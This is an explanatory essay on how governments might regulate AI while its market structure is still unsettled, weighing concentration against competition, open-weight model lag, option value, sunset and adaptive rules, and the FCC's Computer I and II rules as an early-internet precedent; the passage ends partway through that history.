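# Regulating AI while its market structure is still undecided

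## What is still undecided about the AI market, and why does it matter to regulators?

Market structure means how many firms supply a product, how large they are, how easily others can enter, and who controls the inputs. Governments are now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while its market structure is unsettled. Two or three companies that own everything from the computing hardware to the chatbot could end up controlling the most advanced systems. Several rivals could keep overtaking one another for years. Or the technology could spread through models that anyone can copy. Regulators would face different firms and dangers in each case, but they have to choose their tools before knowing which case they are in.

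A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in early December 2026. The developer keeps control of its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine what the model produces. Customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for cases where developers also release the training data and code, which few do.

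The future of the AI market is a case of deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Insurers can use past records to estimate how many houses will burn, but no such records exist for AI, and careful forecasts become outdated quickly. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models, with OpenAI the clear leader. Fourteen months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), by the same two economists, counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. It still found strong forces pushing towards concentration, but described the market as fiercely competitive.

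Governments can respond to these conditions in several ways. They can wait and let general law deal with harms in the meantime, which has option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. They can attach a sunset clause to a rule, so that it ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. They can write an adaptive rule, which has no fixed end but includes a plan for gathering evidence and revising its terms. They can set up a regulatory sandbox, where selected firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. They can also impose an information mandate, which requires firms to publish information or give it to an authority but does not restrict their products.

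### Four layers, unequally concentrated

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT, an application, for a joke. ChatGPT passes the request to a model, GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure runs on processors that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates.

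A few firms hold most of the market in the bottom two layers, chips and cloud computing. Nvidia held 90 per cent of the 2023 market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 74 per cent of the world cloud market. Both figures come from the OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*.

The model layer is harder to characterise. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, counts four substantive providers of closed models and many more of open ones. The application layer seems the most open, with new companies constantly arriving, but Narechania and Sitaraman point out that most of them depend on models, clouds and chips that a few large firms control.

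### The case that AI will concentrate

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Formally, costs are subadditive, meaning that the cost C(Q) of producing a quantity Q is less than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for every way of splitting Q between two producers.

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a question costs one cent. A single firm that answers 100 billion questions spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on answers, or two cents a question. If two firms each train their own model and share the questions equally, each spends $1.5 billion. Together they spend $3 billion, or three cents a question, to answer the same questions. In such a market, the larger firm can always undercut the smaller one.

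Korinek and Vipra find a similar cost structure in foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. They cite estimates that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that such spending on frontier systems has roughly tripled every year. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. Because the same model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, a developer can spread the cost of training across many industries. If training costs grow faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

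Several feedback effects could add to the advantage of scale:

- Users generate data, developers train on it, and the improved model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop is real but not the main source of quality gains.
- Users stay with the product they know, which protects whoever is ahead.
- A laboratory with better models can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and in the extreme case it leaves one laboratory permanently out of reach.

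Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several layers, is another route to dominance. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its office software. Through its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft was for a time OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. An integrated company can deny rivals computing power or favour its own products. It can also lower prices, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledge, because it does not add a separate profit margin at every stage.

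Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that governments should act early. They say that models change every few months, but the organisation of the supply chain is stable enough to regulate now. They favour ex ante regulation, meaning duties that apply in advance, over antitrust suits that come after the harm. They worry that waiting would let a leading firm become entrenched, with a position too hard to undo. Their concern is as much political as economic, because large firms use the time to gain the influence that keeps regulation weak.

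### The reply, and how far it holds

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training a model is expensive and answering queries with it is cheap. They deny that this leads to monopoly, first because fast followers can catch up for far less money. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a considerably better model, for just over $5 million.

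Goldstein and Salib give two causes for this. First, better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same result costs an eighth as much after two years. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, following a power law, so a follower with a fraction of the leader's budget ends up only a little behind. They add that railways would have had little monopoly power if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century.

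One reply to the data-loop argument is that developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning. Engineers build a virtual environment full of hard problems with checkable answers, the model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Good environments are the scarce input, and a firm can build them without any customers.

Goldstein and Salib argue in their reply that some market power may be useful, because a firm that expects competitors to copy its work at once has little reason to invest. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, to argue that innovation peaks somewhere between monopoly and perfect competition. Four or so leaders with followers close behind might be near that point. Even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly, they would advise doing nothing, at least for now.

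The argument from fast followers is the strongest part of Goldstein and Salib's case, and the record since 2023 supports it. The rest is more doubtful because it relies on the vigour of present competition, with its falling prices and frequent changes of leader, which the theory of concentration also predicts for a market's early years. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms also began with rapid entry and heavy losses, which the entrants accepted because each hoped to be the survivor. Fierce competition in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether the market will stay competitive or soon become concentrated.

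The two camps agree more than they appear to that the answer depends on the size of fixed costs relative to demand. In the example above, duplication raised total costs by 50 per cent. If demand grows tenfold and training still costs $1 billion, one firm spends $11 billion and two spend $12 billion, so duplication adds only 9 per cent. Costs are still subadditive, but the gap is too small to justify a regulatory regime. If the training cost also grows tenfold, one firm spends $20 billion and two spend $30 billion, and duplication again adds 50 per cent.

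Goldstein and Salib compare a training cost of around $1 billion for a leading model with more than $10 billion in revenue. That reassuring ratio counts only the training run. Elsewhere in the same essay, they describe frontier companies putting all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. Research is also a fixed cost, and if it is included, the ratio is no longer reassuring. This objection matters much less for companies behind the frontier, because they can copy much of that research cheaply.

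User data may also matter again. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), expects closed laboratories to pull ahead in one technical area where they could apply reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. That would join reinforcement learning and user data, which Goldstein and Salib keep apart. Goldstein and Salib also set aside chips, cloud and vertical integration to keep their analysis of models clear. That is reasonable for an essay on models, but it leaves them with no answer to the claim that control of the lower layers will decide who survives in the upper ones.

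### What the figures show

OECD data provide a check on both accounts. The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. The number of firms offering the best performance at a given price grew from 2 to 8 over three years, including newcomers from the United States and China, and a firm typically stayed in that group for only a few months.

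These figures are good evidence of a contestable market, one in which the threat of entry or switching restrains even a few large firms. But the evidence has limits. A cheap, middling model can be on the price-performance frontier, so the 8 firms there are not necessarily all at the limit of capability. The OECD found little data on market shares, and one of the 47 developers could have most of the customers. Bills may not fall with the price per token (the fragment of text by which providers charge), because AI agents that work through long tasks use far more tokens than chatbots do.

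Further down the supply chain, the market looks more concentrated. Besides the shares of Nvidia and the big cloud providers, the OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and that forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. The chip and cloud shares date from 2023, and Nvidia has since faced more serious competition, including from Google's chips. Even so, a company that wants to train a frontier model still has very few sources of computing power. The OECD's economists therefore warn that early intervention may hamper innovation, while late intervention may come after concentration has become entrenched.

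### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

If Goldstein and Salib are right, much depends on how long imitators take to catch up with a frontier model. The delay has to be long enough to reward the leading developer but short enough for competition to limit its prices. Open-weight models make this delay measurable.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases trailed by 71 to 130 days, with no clear trend.

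Other measures give a similar order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests whose contents are private. The difference may arise because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which suggests that the shorter estimates somewhat understate the lag.

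All of these comparisons use models that the public can buy, which are becoming a weaker guide to the frontier. Anthropic released its Mythos models only to selected companies, for cybersecurity reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models until safety and security measures keep pace. Amodei also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls this a substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

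If a leading company withholds its best model while open developers keep publishing theirs, the measured gap between them appears to close even though the company's real lead may be growing. The OECD's economists also treat the restricted release of Mythos as a competition problem, because companies with early access gain an advantage over those without it, even if there is a good safety reason for the restriction.

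### Three futures

The evidence leaves room for three quite different outcomes.

In the first possible future, a few integrated firms control the market. This happens either because fixed costs grow faster than demand or because one or two laboratories use their own models to speed up research so much that followers can't catch up. The surviving companies own chips and clouds or are tied to a company that does. Most businesses rent AI from them on whatever terms they offer.

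Today's market, by the OECD's figures, is closer to a contested oligopoly. In such a market, perhaps four to eight developers stay within months of one another, the lead changes hands, customers switch, and prices keep falling. The chip and cloud layers underneath may remain concentrated.

The third possibility is that open-weight models spread widely. The lag stays short, most users find a free model good enough, and thousands of organisations run and modify their own copies. This outcome depends on policy as well as technology. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The outcome also depends on somebody continuing to pay to train models that are then given away.

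A safety rule might require developers to submit each new model to government testers and let the government order a dangerous model off the market. This rule suits a market with a few integrated firms, because the testers deal with only a handful of companies, and each can obey a withdrawal order by cutting off access to its servers. Under wide diffusion, testing still gives the government one chance to catch a problem, but a withdrawal order is nearly useless. Copies are already on machines around the world, some with their safeguards removed, and the developer cannot recall them.

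A competition rule can go wrong in the same way. Narechania and Sitaraman propose, among other tools borrowed from railway and utility law, duties to serve all customers on equal terms and at regulated rates. These duties suit a future in which a few integrated firms could otherwise shut out any business that competes with them. In a contested oligopoly, the regulated rates could do harm. Based on the OECD's index, a rate fixed in January 2024 and never updated would have been nearly five times the market level by April 2026. Goldstein and Salib would add that setting prices discourages the investment that drove prices down. The equal-terms duty is less risky, but it would need an exception for safety. Without one, it would have barred Anthropic from restricting Mythos to a few chosen customers.

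## When should a regulator act now, wait, or act provisionally?

Regulators would like to understand a market before choosing rules for it, but they tend to gain that understanding late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can still change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

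Collingridge also looked for ways round the dilemma. Genus and Stirling think his successors have neglected this part of his work (*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He advised decision-makers to keep several technological options open and to ask what each choice would cost to correct if it proved mistaken, which he called the control cost. He thought this cost was highest for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Chip factories and data centres fit that description well. Open-weight models don't fit it because they need little infrastructure, but nobody can recall them once they are released.

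*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but seldom prevents effective regulation. For example, governments reduced car pollution after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. This worked partly because pollution follows well-understood physical and chemical laws, even when the machine producing it is new. But late regulation succeeds only if the damage has not become irreversible in the meantime. The article's harder cases include technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, which is a fair description of general-purpose AI.

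Economists have studied monopoly for well over a century and can predict roughly how a concentrated AI market would affect prices and entry, but not whether the market will become concentrated. With the dangers of the models themselves, both the harm and its likelihood are uncertain.

### What waiting is worth

A decision-maker can gain information by putting off an irreversible step, and economists now call the value of that information quasi-option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year introduced the concept.

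The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can clear for farming or preserve. The owner knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest may turn out to contain. If the owner clears it now, the forest is gone. If the owner keeps it for one period and then learns its value, either choice is still open. A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares only two commitments, clearing now (with expected value ED) and preserving forever (EP). It leaves out the expected value of waiting, EW. Quasi-option value is the difference between waiting and the better of the two commitments:

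quasi-option value = EW − max(ED, EP)

Quasi-option value is positive only when the decision-maker is uncertain, the step is hard to reverse, and time will bring relevant information. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive whether or not the owner developed the land. That assumption suits some questions about AI much better than others. One study of Costa Rican forests, described by the OECD, found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries.

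In the forest only one choice is irreversible, but in regulation both acting and waiting often are. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes both problems in pollution policy. Regulators have a reason to wait because companies that install expensive equipment to obey a rule can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. They also have a reason to act now, since greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years and some damage to ecosystems is permanent. The net effect depends on how large each uncertainty is and how quickly it will be resolved. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from climate models, where fast learning and a slow-moving climate can favour waiting, while slow learning and a near tipping point favour early action.

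Both a company's lead in AI and a rule regulating AI can become hard to undo. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of nuclear power. Researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules also favored them. Light water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although experts at the time did not think they were the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Option value can therefore be an argument for or against a rule, depending on whether the company's lead or the rule would be harder to undo.

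### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody has estimated them for AI, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose there are two periods, and nobody knows until the start of the second whether the AI market will consolidate around a few companies. The probability of consolidation is 0.4. A rule adopted now, say a duty to deal with rivals on equal terms, is worth 100 if the market consolidates. If the market stays competitive, the rule has no benefit and does harm worth 30 in each period it remains in force. A regulator that waits until the second period to adopt the rule gets only 40 of the 100, because the leading companies have become entrenched by then.

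| Policy | Market consolidates | Market stays competitive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | +100 | −60 | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 |
| Wait one period | +40 | 0 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Sunset rule that always lapses when unneeded | +100 | −30 | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30 = 22 |

A regulator that considered only permanent commitments would adopt the rule, because adopting it is worth 4 and never acting is worth 0. Waiting is worth 16, so the quasi-option value is 12. The sunset rule is better than waiting because it protects the market while leading firms would otherwise entrench themselves, and if the danger doesn't appear, the loss is 30 instead of the 60 under a permanent rule.

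That result depends on lawmakers letting the rule lapse if it proves unneeded. If they do so only a fraction r of the time, the sunset rule is worth 4 + 18r. At r = 0 it is a permanent rule, worth 4. Waiting is worth 16, so the sunset rule is better only if lawmakers drop unneeded rules more than two-thirds of the time. Whether real legislatures do so is an empirical question. The calculation also assumes that lawmakers never drop a rule that is still needed.

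The example has so far assumed that a regulator who waits will always notice if the market consolidates. If the regulator would notice only half the time, waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 8 instead of 16. A reporting duty that made detection certain would therefore be worth 8 before subtracting its own costs, and it would not restrict any product.

The calculations above assume that the benefit remaining after a period of waiting is 40. The faster market leaders become entrenched, the lower this figure is, and changing it changes the ranking of the options.

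| Benefit left after waiting | Value of waiting | How often an unneeded rule must lapse for a sunset rule to beat waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Sunset rule wins even if it never lapses |
| 10 | 4 | More than never |
| 25 | 10 | More than one time in three |
| 40 | 16 | More than two times in three |
| 55 | 22 | Can only tie, by lapsing every time |
| 70 | 28 | Waiting always wins |

Much of the disagreement over concentration is about the first column. Narechania and Sitaraman would put the figure low, while Goldstein and Salib, who count on fast followers, would put it high and would probably lower the 0.4 as well. The example leaves out the possibility that a rule changes the probability of consolidation in the market it is meant to protect, for instance by loading small companies with legal costs. This effect could matter a good deal.

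### When the technology itself may be dangerous

In the example, information arrives by itself, but people learn much of what they know about a technology by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning. Learning by doing means scaling a technology up and seeing what happens. Learning by waiting means holding its scale steady so that slow side effects, for example, have time to appear. Scaling up risks an irreversible commitment to something harmful, while waiting delays any good the technology would do.

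The model has one regulator and one firm, and neither knows at the outset whether the technology is good or bad. The firm chooses a level of development or deployment, which can rise or stay the same but never fall. The higher the level, the more society gains if the technology is good and the more it loses if the technology is bad. The firm's payoff is a convex function of society's, so its losses are smaller relative to its gains than society's are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scaling up would bring society a gain of 100 or a loss of 100, that the firm would gain 100 or lose only 10, and that the chance of a good outcome is 30 per cent. Society expects to lose 40 but the firm expects to gain 23, so the firm will want to go ahead. The firm may also know more than the regulator, who can't tell how the firm is learning.

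Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it knows and might still learn. The firm can do as it likes below the cap and pays nothing, but the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, which amounts to a ban. As evidence comes in, the regulator raises the cap quickly, slowly or not at all.

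Their Theorem 1 proves that no other scheme of caps, taxes or payments, within a broad class, gives society a better guaranteed result. "Guaranteed" refers to the worst case over every way the firm might be learning and every set of preferences of the kind just described. The proof has two parts:

- The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case the regulator can do no better than steer the technology directly, so no scheme can promise more than direct control would deliver.
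- The speed limit always delivers at least that much. A firm that goes up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. A firm that stops short has a reason for caution, and since it is keener to gamble than society is, a reason good enough for the firm is good enough for society.

If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent scheme with this double guarantee (Theorem 2). Time-consistency means that the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would clearly serve it better, so it doesn't need the power to bind itself in advance. This removes one common reason for governments to abandon their plans, but it doesn't address lobbying or inertia, which are more likely to keep a rule in place after it is no longer needed.

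The model concerns a dangerous technology but leaves out market structure, including rivals, entrants and any leader whose position becomes harder to challenge while the regulator waits. A cap on scaling might let followers catch up with the leader, or it might lock in the companies' ranking at the time, and the theorems don't establish which. They also assume that the regulator can enforce the cap, which it could hardly do for open-weight models. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how to monitor them. Writing in June 2026, they thought that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments" had been premature, and that policy action might still be some way off.

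A technology's danger can also change over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their results to a technology that may turn from bad to good while researchers and lawmakers work on its risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies that case when the productivity of safety research is unknown. It applies an old point from the economics of pollution control, that each kind of rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A ceiling on risk leaves the date of the next model uncertain, while a deadline leaves that model's risk uncertain.

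### Planning without a probability

The 0.4 probability of consolidation in the worked example was invented. Under deep uncertainty nobody can supply a real one, and the best policy depends on this number. With the other numbers unchanged, a sunset rule that always lapses on time beats waiting only if the chance of consolidation is above one in three, and a permanent rule beats waiting only if it is above one in two. Two advisers who agreed about every cost and benefit would recommend different policies if one put the chance at 30 per cent and the other at 40.

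Robert Lempert and co-authors at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this situation called robust decision making. Analysts start with a candidate policy instead of a forecast. They run it through many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, amend it, and run it again. They often score policies by regret, the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best policy for that future.

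In the worked example, the best available result if the market consolidates is 100, so a regulator that waited and got 40 has a regret of 60. If the market stays competitive, the best result is 0, so a regulator that imposed a permanent rule and got -60 also has a regret of 60. A sunset rule that lapses on time has no regret in the consolidated market and 30 in the competitive one. Without using any probabilities, the calculation shows that its worst-case regret is half that of the other two options. But if lawmakers never let the rule lapse, its worst-case regret rises to 60, the same as the others.

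Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues worked on a related method for water management in the Netherlands, where planners have to build flood defences without knowing how fast the sea will rise. The planners map several sequences of measures and work out the conditions under which each measure would stop working. They start with a measure that leaves good options for the next one. Then they monitor signposts, which are indicators of how the future is unfolding, and set a trigger for each, the value at which they will move to the next measure. This lets them decide in advance what to do at a given sea level without predicting when the sea will reach it.

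An AI regulator could borrow the method. Its signposts might include the number of companies that offer the best performance for the price (8 in the OECD's count), how far open-weight models lag, and the largest developers' customer shares. It might decide in advance, for instance, to impose equal-terms duties if the number of companies stayed at three or below for a year. No evidence yet supports any such trigger, and setting one would be difficult.

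The trigger must be reached before entrenchment is complete, or the regulator is back to capturing 40 out of 100. The signposts can also mislead, as the lag of open-weight models did once Anthropic kept Mythos from general sale. A company that knows the trigger may even mislead on purpose by staying just short of it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats this circumvention as a separate category of risk. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, and scenario planning for extreme outcomes, so that officials have imagined them before they happen.

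### Forbearance, preparation or precaution

Three positions in the American and European debate rest on these ideas, openly or not.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research organisation, uses option value to argue for restraint. In comments to the White House's science office, it recommends "strategic forbearance": agencies should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, and gather evidence before writing rules specific to the technology. ICLE reasons that markets correct mistakes, because products nobody wants disappear, while a bad rule keeps the force of law. Bryan and Teodoridis support part of this. They note that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, published in 2021 and more than 100 pages long, did not mention large language models. They conclude that uncertainty favours liability after harm, with advance restrictions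 only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms.

ICLE cites the US Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as its precedent. By ICLE's account, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules for private human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their consent. The agency continued to license launches, investigate accidents and enforce safety standards for the general public. ICLE credits this arrangement with a thriving industry and enough flight data to base rules on.

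The precedent supports a narrower policy than ICLE draws from it. Congress delayed rules to protect people who had agreed to the risk, but protected everyone else from the start. Most people whom a powerful AI model could harm have not agreed to the risk. The law also concerned passenger safety, so it doesn't help a regulator decide what to do if companies become entrenched while it waits.

ICLE also asks Congress to preempt state laws on the design, development and training of models, arguing that conflicting state laws burden companies and keep small ones out of the market. Such broad preemption is itself hard to reverse. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes this point about a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Senate removed from a bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a broad preemption law would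 probably stay in place once enacted, and a federal replacement might never come. On option-value grounds, this argument is stronger than ICLE's. ICLE does apply its own principle to future AI regulations, asking that they include sunset clauses and be reviewed periodically.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, propose "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build. They therefore recommend reporting and transparency duties, protection for whistleblowers, government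 testing of models, better security at AI laboratories, higher pay for technical officials, and definitions that an agency can update without a new statute.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because it would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political effort on such preparation. Even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being a waste, they argue, a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important invention in human history would repay it a thousand times over. A supporter of strict licensing could make the same argument for any restriction with a small chance of averting disaster. Winter and Bullock avoid this by counting harm to innovation separately, as the only downside that governments need to worry about. Their case therefore depends heavily on the claim that preparation does almost no such harm.

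Supporters of the precautionary principle object that neither forbearance nor preparation stops anything dangerous. The strictest form of the principle forbids an activity until those proposing it show that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject that version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the costs of acting against the costs of not acting. They answer the argument that a risk of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit by saying that development would continue in authoritarian states whatever democracies did, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war.

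These replies don't remove the precautionary side's best point, that waiting has option value only if the regulator can still stop the technology when bad news arrives. Learning from accidents, as ICLE recommends, requires accidents that people survive and notice. If a dangerous capability appears within months, a well-staffed agency with no legal power to halt a release will have information but little means of acting on it. Bullock (2026) partly agrees. He writes that someone confident that strict regulation would do more good than harm could reasonably find radical optionality insufficient, though still better than the status quo. Pindyck's reasoning suggests restricting in advance the few actions whose harms nobody could reverse, such as releasing the weights of a model already known to be dangerous, and waiting on the rest. Bryan and Teodoridis report a similar result by the economists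 Acemoglu and Lensman. When harms may be irreversible and taxes can't be tailored to each industry, a government may do best to keep a technology out of high-risk sectors until safer ones have tested it.

### Does preparing to regulate cost innovation almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock describe the burden of their programme as negligible, but they don't estimate what companies would spend, so the claim depends on their examples. The best example is a rule proposed by the Biden administration that would have required developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security about their safety test results and how they protected their models' weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of these companies objected to the basic idea in their comments to the bureau, though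 OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to the content and frequency of the reports and stressed that the government must keep them secure. The bureau abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so there is no compliance record to check.

Complying with such a duty costs more than sending an email. The developer also has to run the tests, document its security measures and have lawyers check the result. The extra cost would still be small for the largest developers, because they do much of this work anyway.

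The claim holds up less well for other parts of the programme, largely by Winter and Bullock's own account. Transparency duties that expose trade secrets hinder innovation. Audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reports. Whistleblower protection may bring frivolous lawsuits and, if drafted too broadly, could help employees take valuable secrets. Flexible definitions may leave a company unsure whether a rule covers it. The European AI Office has called the question of when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications". LawAI, in announcing its essay *Radical Optionality* (2026), also grants that some safety measures hinder innovation, and limits the claim to policies that don't.

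Another drawback, which a compliance budget would not show, is that an agency with staff, data and legal powers is more likely to use them. Investors may allow for that long before the agency acts. Winter and Bullock compare creating such an agency to giving the government a hammer and hoping that it won't imagine nails. They propose that elected politicians supervise the agency, but admit that they can't rule out abuse.

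Preparation can be worthwhile even if its cost isn't negligible. In the worked example, reporting was worth 8 to a regulator that would otherwise miss half of all consolidations, while the full rule cost 30 per period in a competitive market. Reporting would therefore be worthwhile if it cost up to about a quarter as much per period as the rule. The evidence is stronger that preparation costs little enough to be worthwhile than that its cost is negligible, at least for duties that fall on a handful of rich companies.

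Whether those duties keep falling only on rich companies depends on how the market develops. If only five developers build capable models, each can afford a compliance team. If dozens do, including start-ups and university groups, the same paperwork will take a much larger share of each one's budget, and ICLE's warning that fixed legal costs keep small firms out would apply. A government could exempt small developers, but then it would get no information from some of the new developers it most needs to track.

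## What did light regulation of the early internet achieve?

When the internet took off in the 1990s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) left online services alone but told telephone companies in detail how to treat those services. The internet ran over telephone lines, and few American businesses were more heavily regulated than the companies that owned them. Advocates of restraint often cite the early American internet, which in the popular account flourished because the government stayed away. Winter and Bullock use a mild form of this argument when they write that Washington's hands-off approach to the internet looks better in hindsight than its attempt to regulate home taping in advance. Because the FCC's two policies were in force at the same time, it is hard to credit either one alone for the internet's growth.

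### Free services on regulated lines

By the mid-1960s companies were selling computing over the telephone network, most of which belonged to American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T). The FCC could have treated these sellers as common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms at published rates. That would have burdened a young and competitive industry. But if the FCC did nothing, AT&T could overcharge rival computing firms for the lines they needed, or use its income from telephone customers to sell its own computing below cost.

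The FCC adopted its Computer I rules in 1971, after an inquiry it opened in 1966. Under these rules, the agency regulated communications, left data processing unregulated, and judged services that combined the two case by case. So many services soon combined them that this test became unworkable. In *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the next set of rules and observed that new technology had made Computer I nearly obsolete even as the FCC was putting it into effect.

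The replacement, Computer II, took five years and thousands of pages of comments. The FCC's new test, adopted in 1980, was whether a company sold anything beyond transmission, rather than what kind of processing its computer did. Basic service was the capacity to move information, such as over a telephone line. Enhanced service used computer processing to change the customer's information, add to it, or let the customer interact with stored data. Voicemail was an enhanced service, and so, later, was internet access. The FCC regulated only basic service. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) compares the telephone line to an oil pipeline and the internet provider to a refinery along its route.

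Under Computer II, carriers had to keep selling basic service to all customers on equal terms, while the FCC left the prices of enhanced services to the market. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary. According to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, it was the only carrier the FCC considered dominant. Other carriers could sell enhanced services directly but had to keep separate accounts and charge themselves the tariff for the lines they used. The FCC also preempted state rules that conflicted with the scheme.

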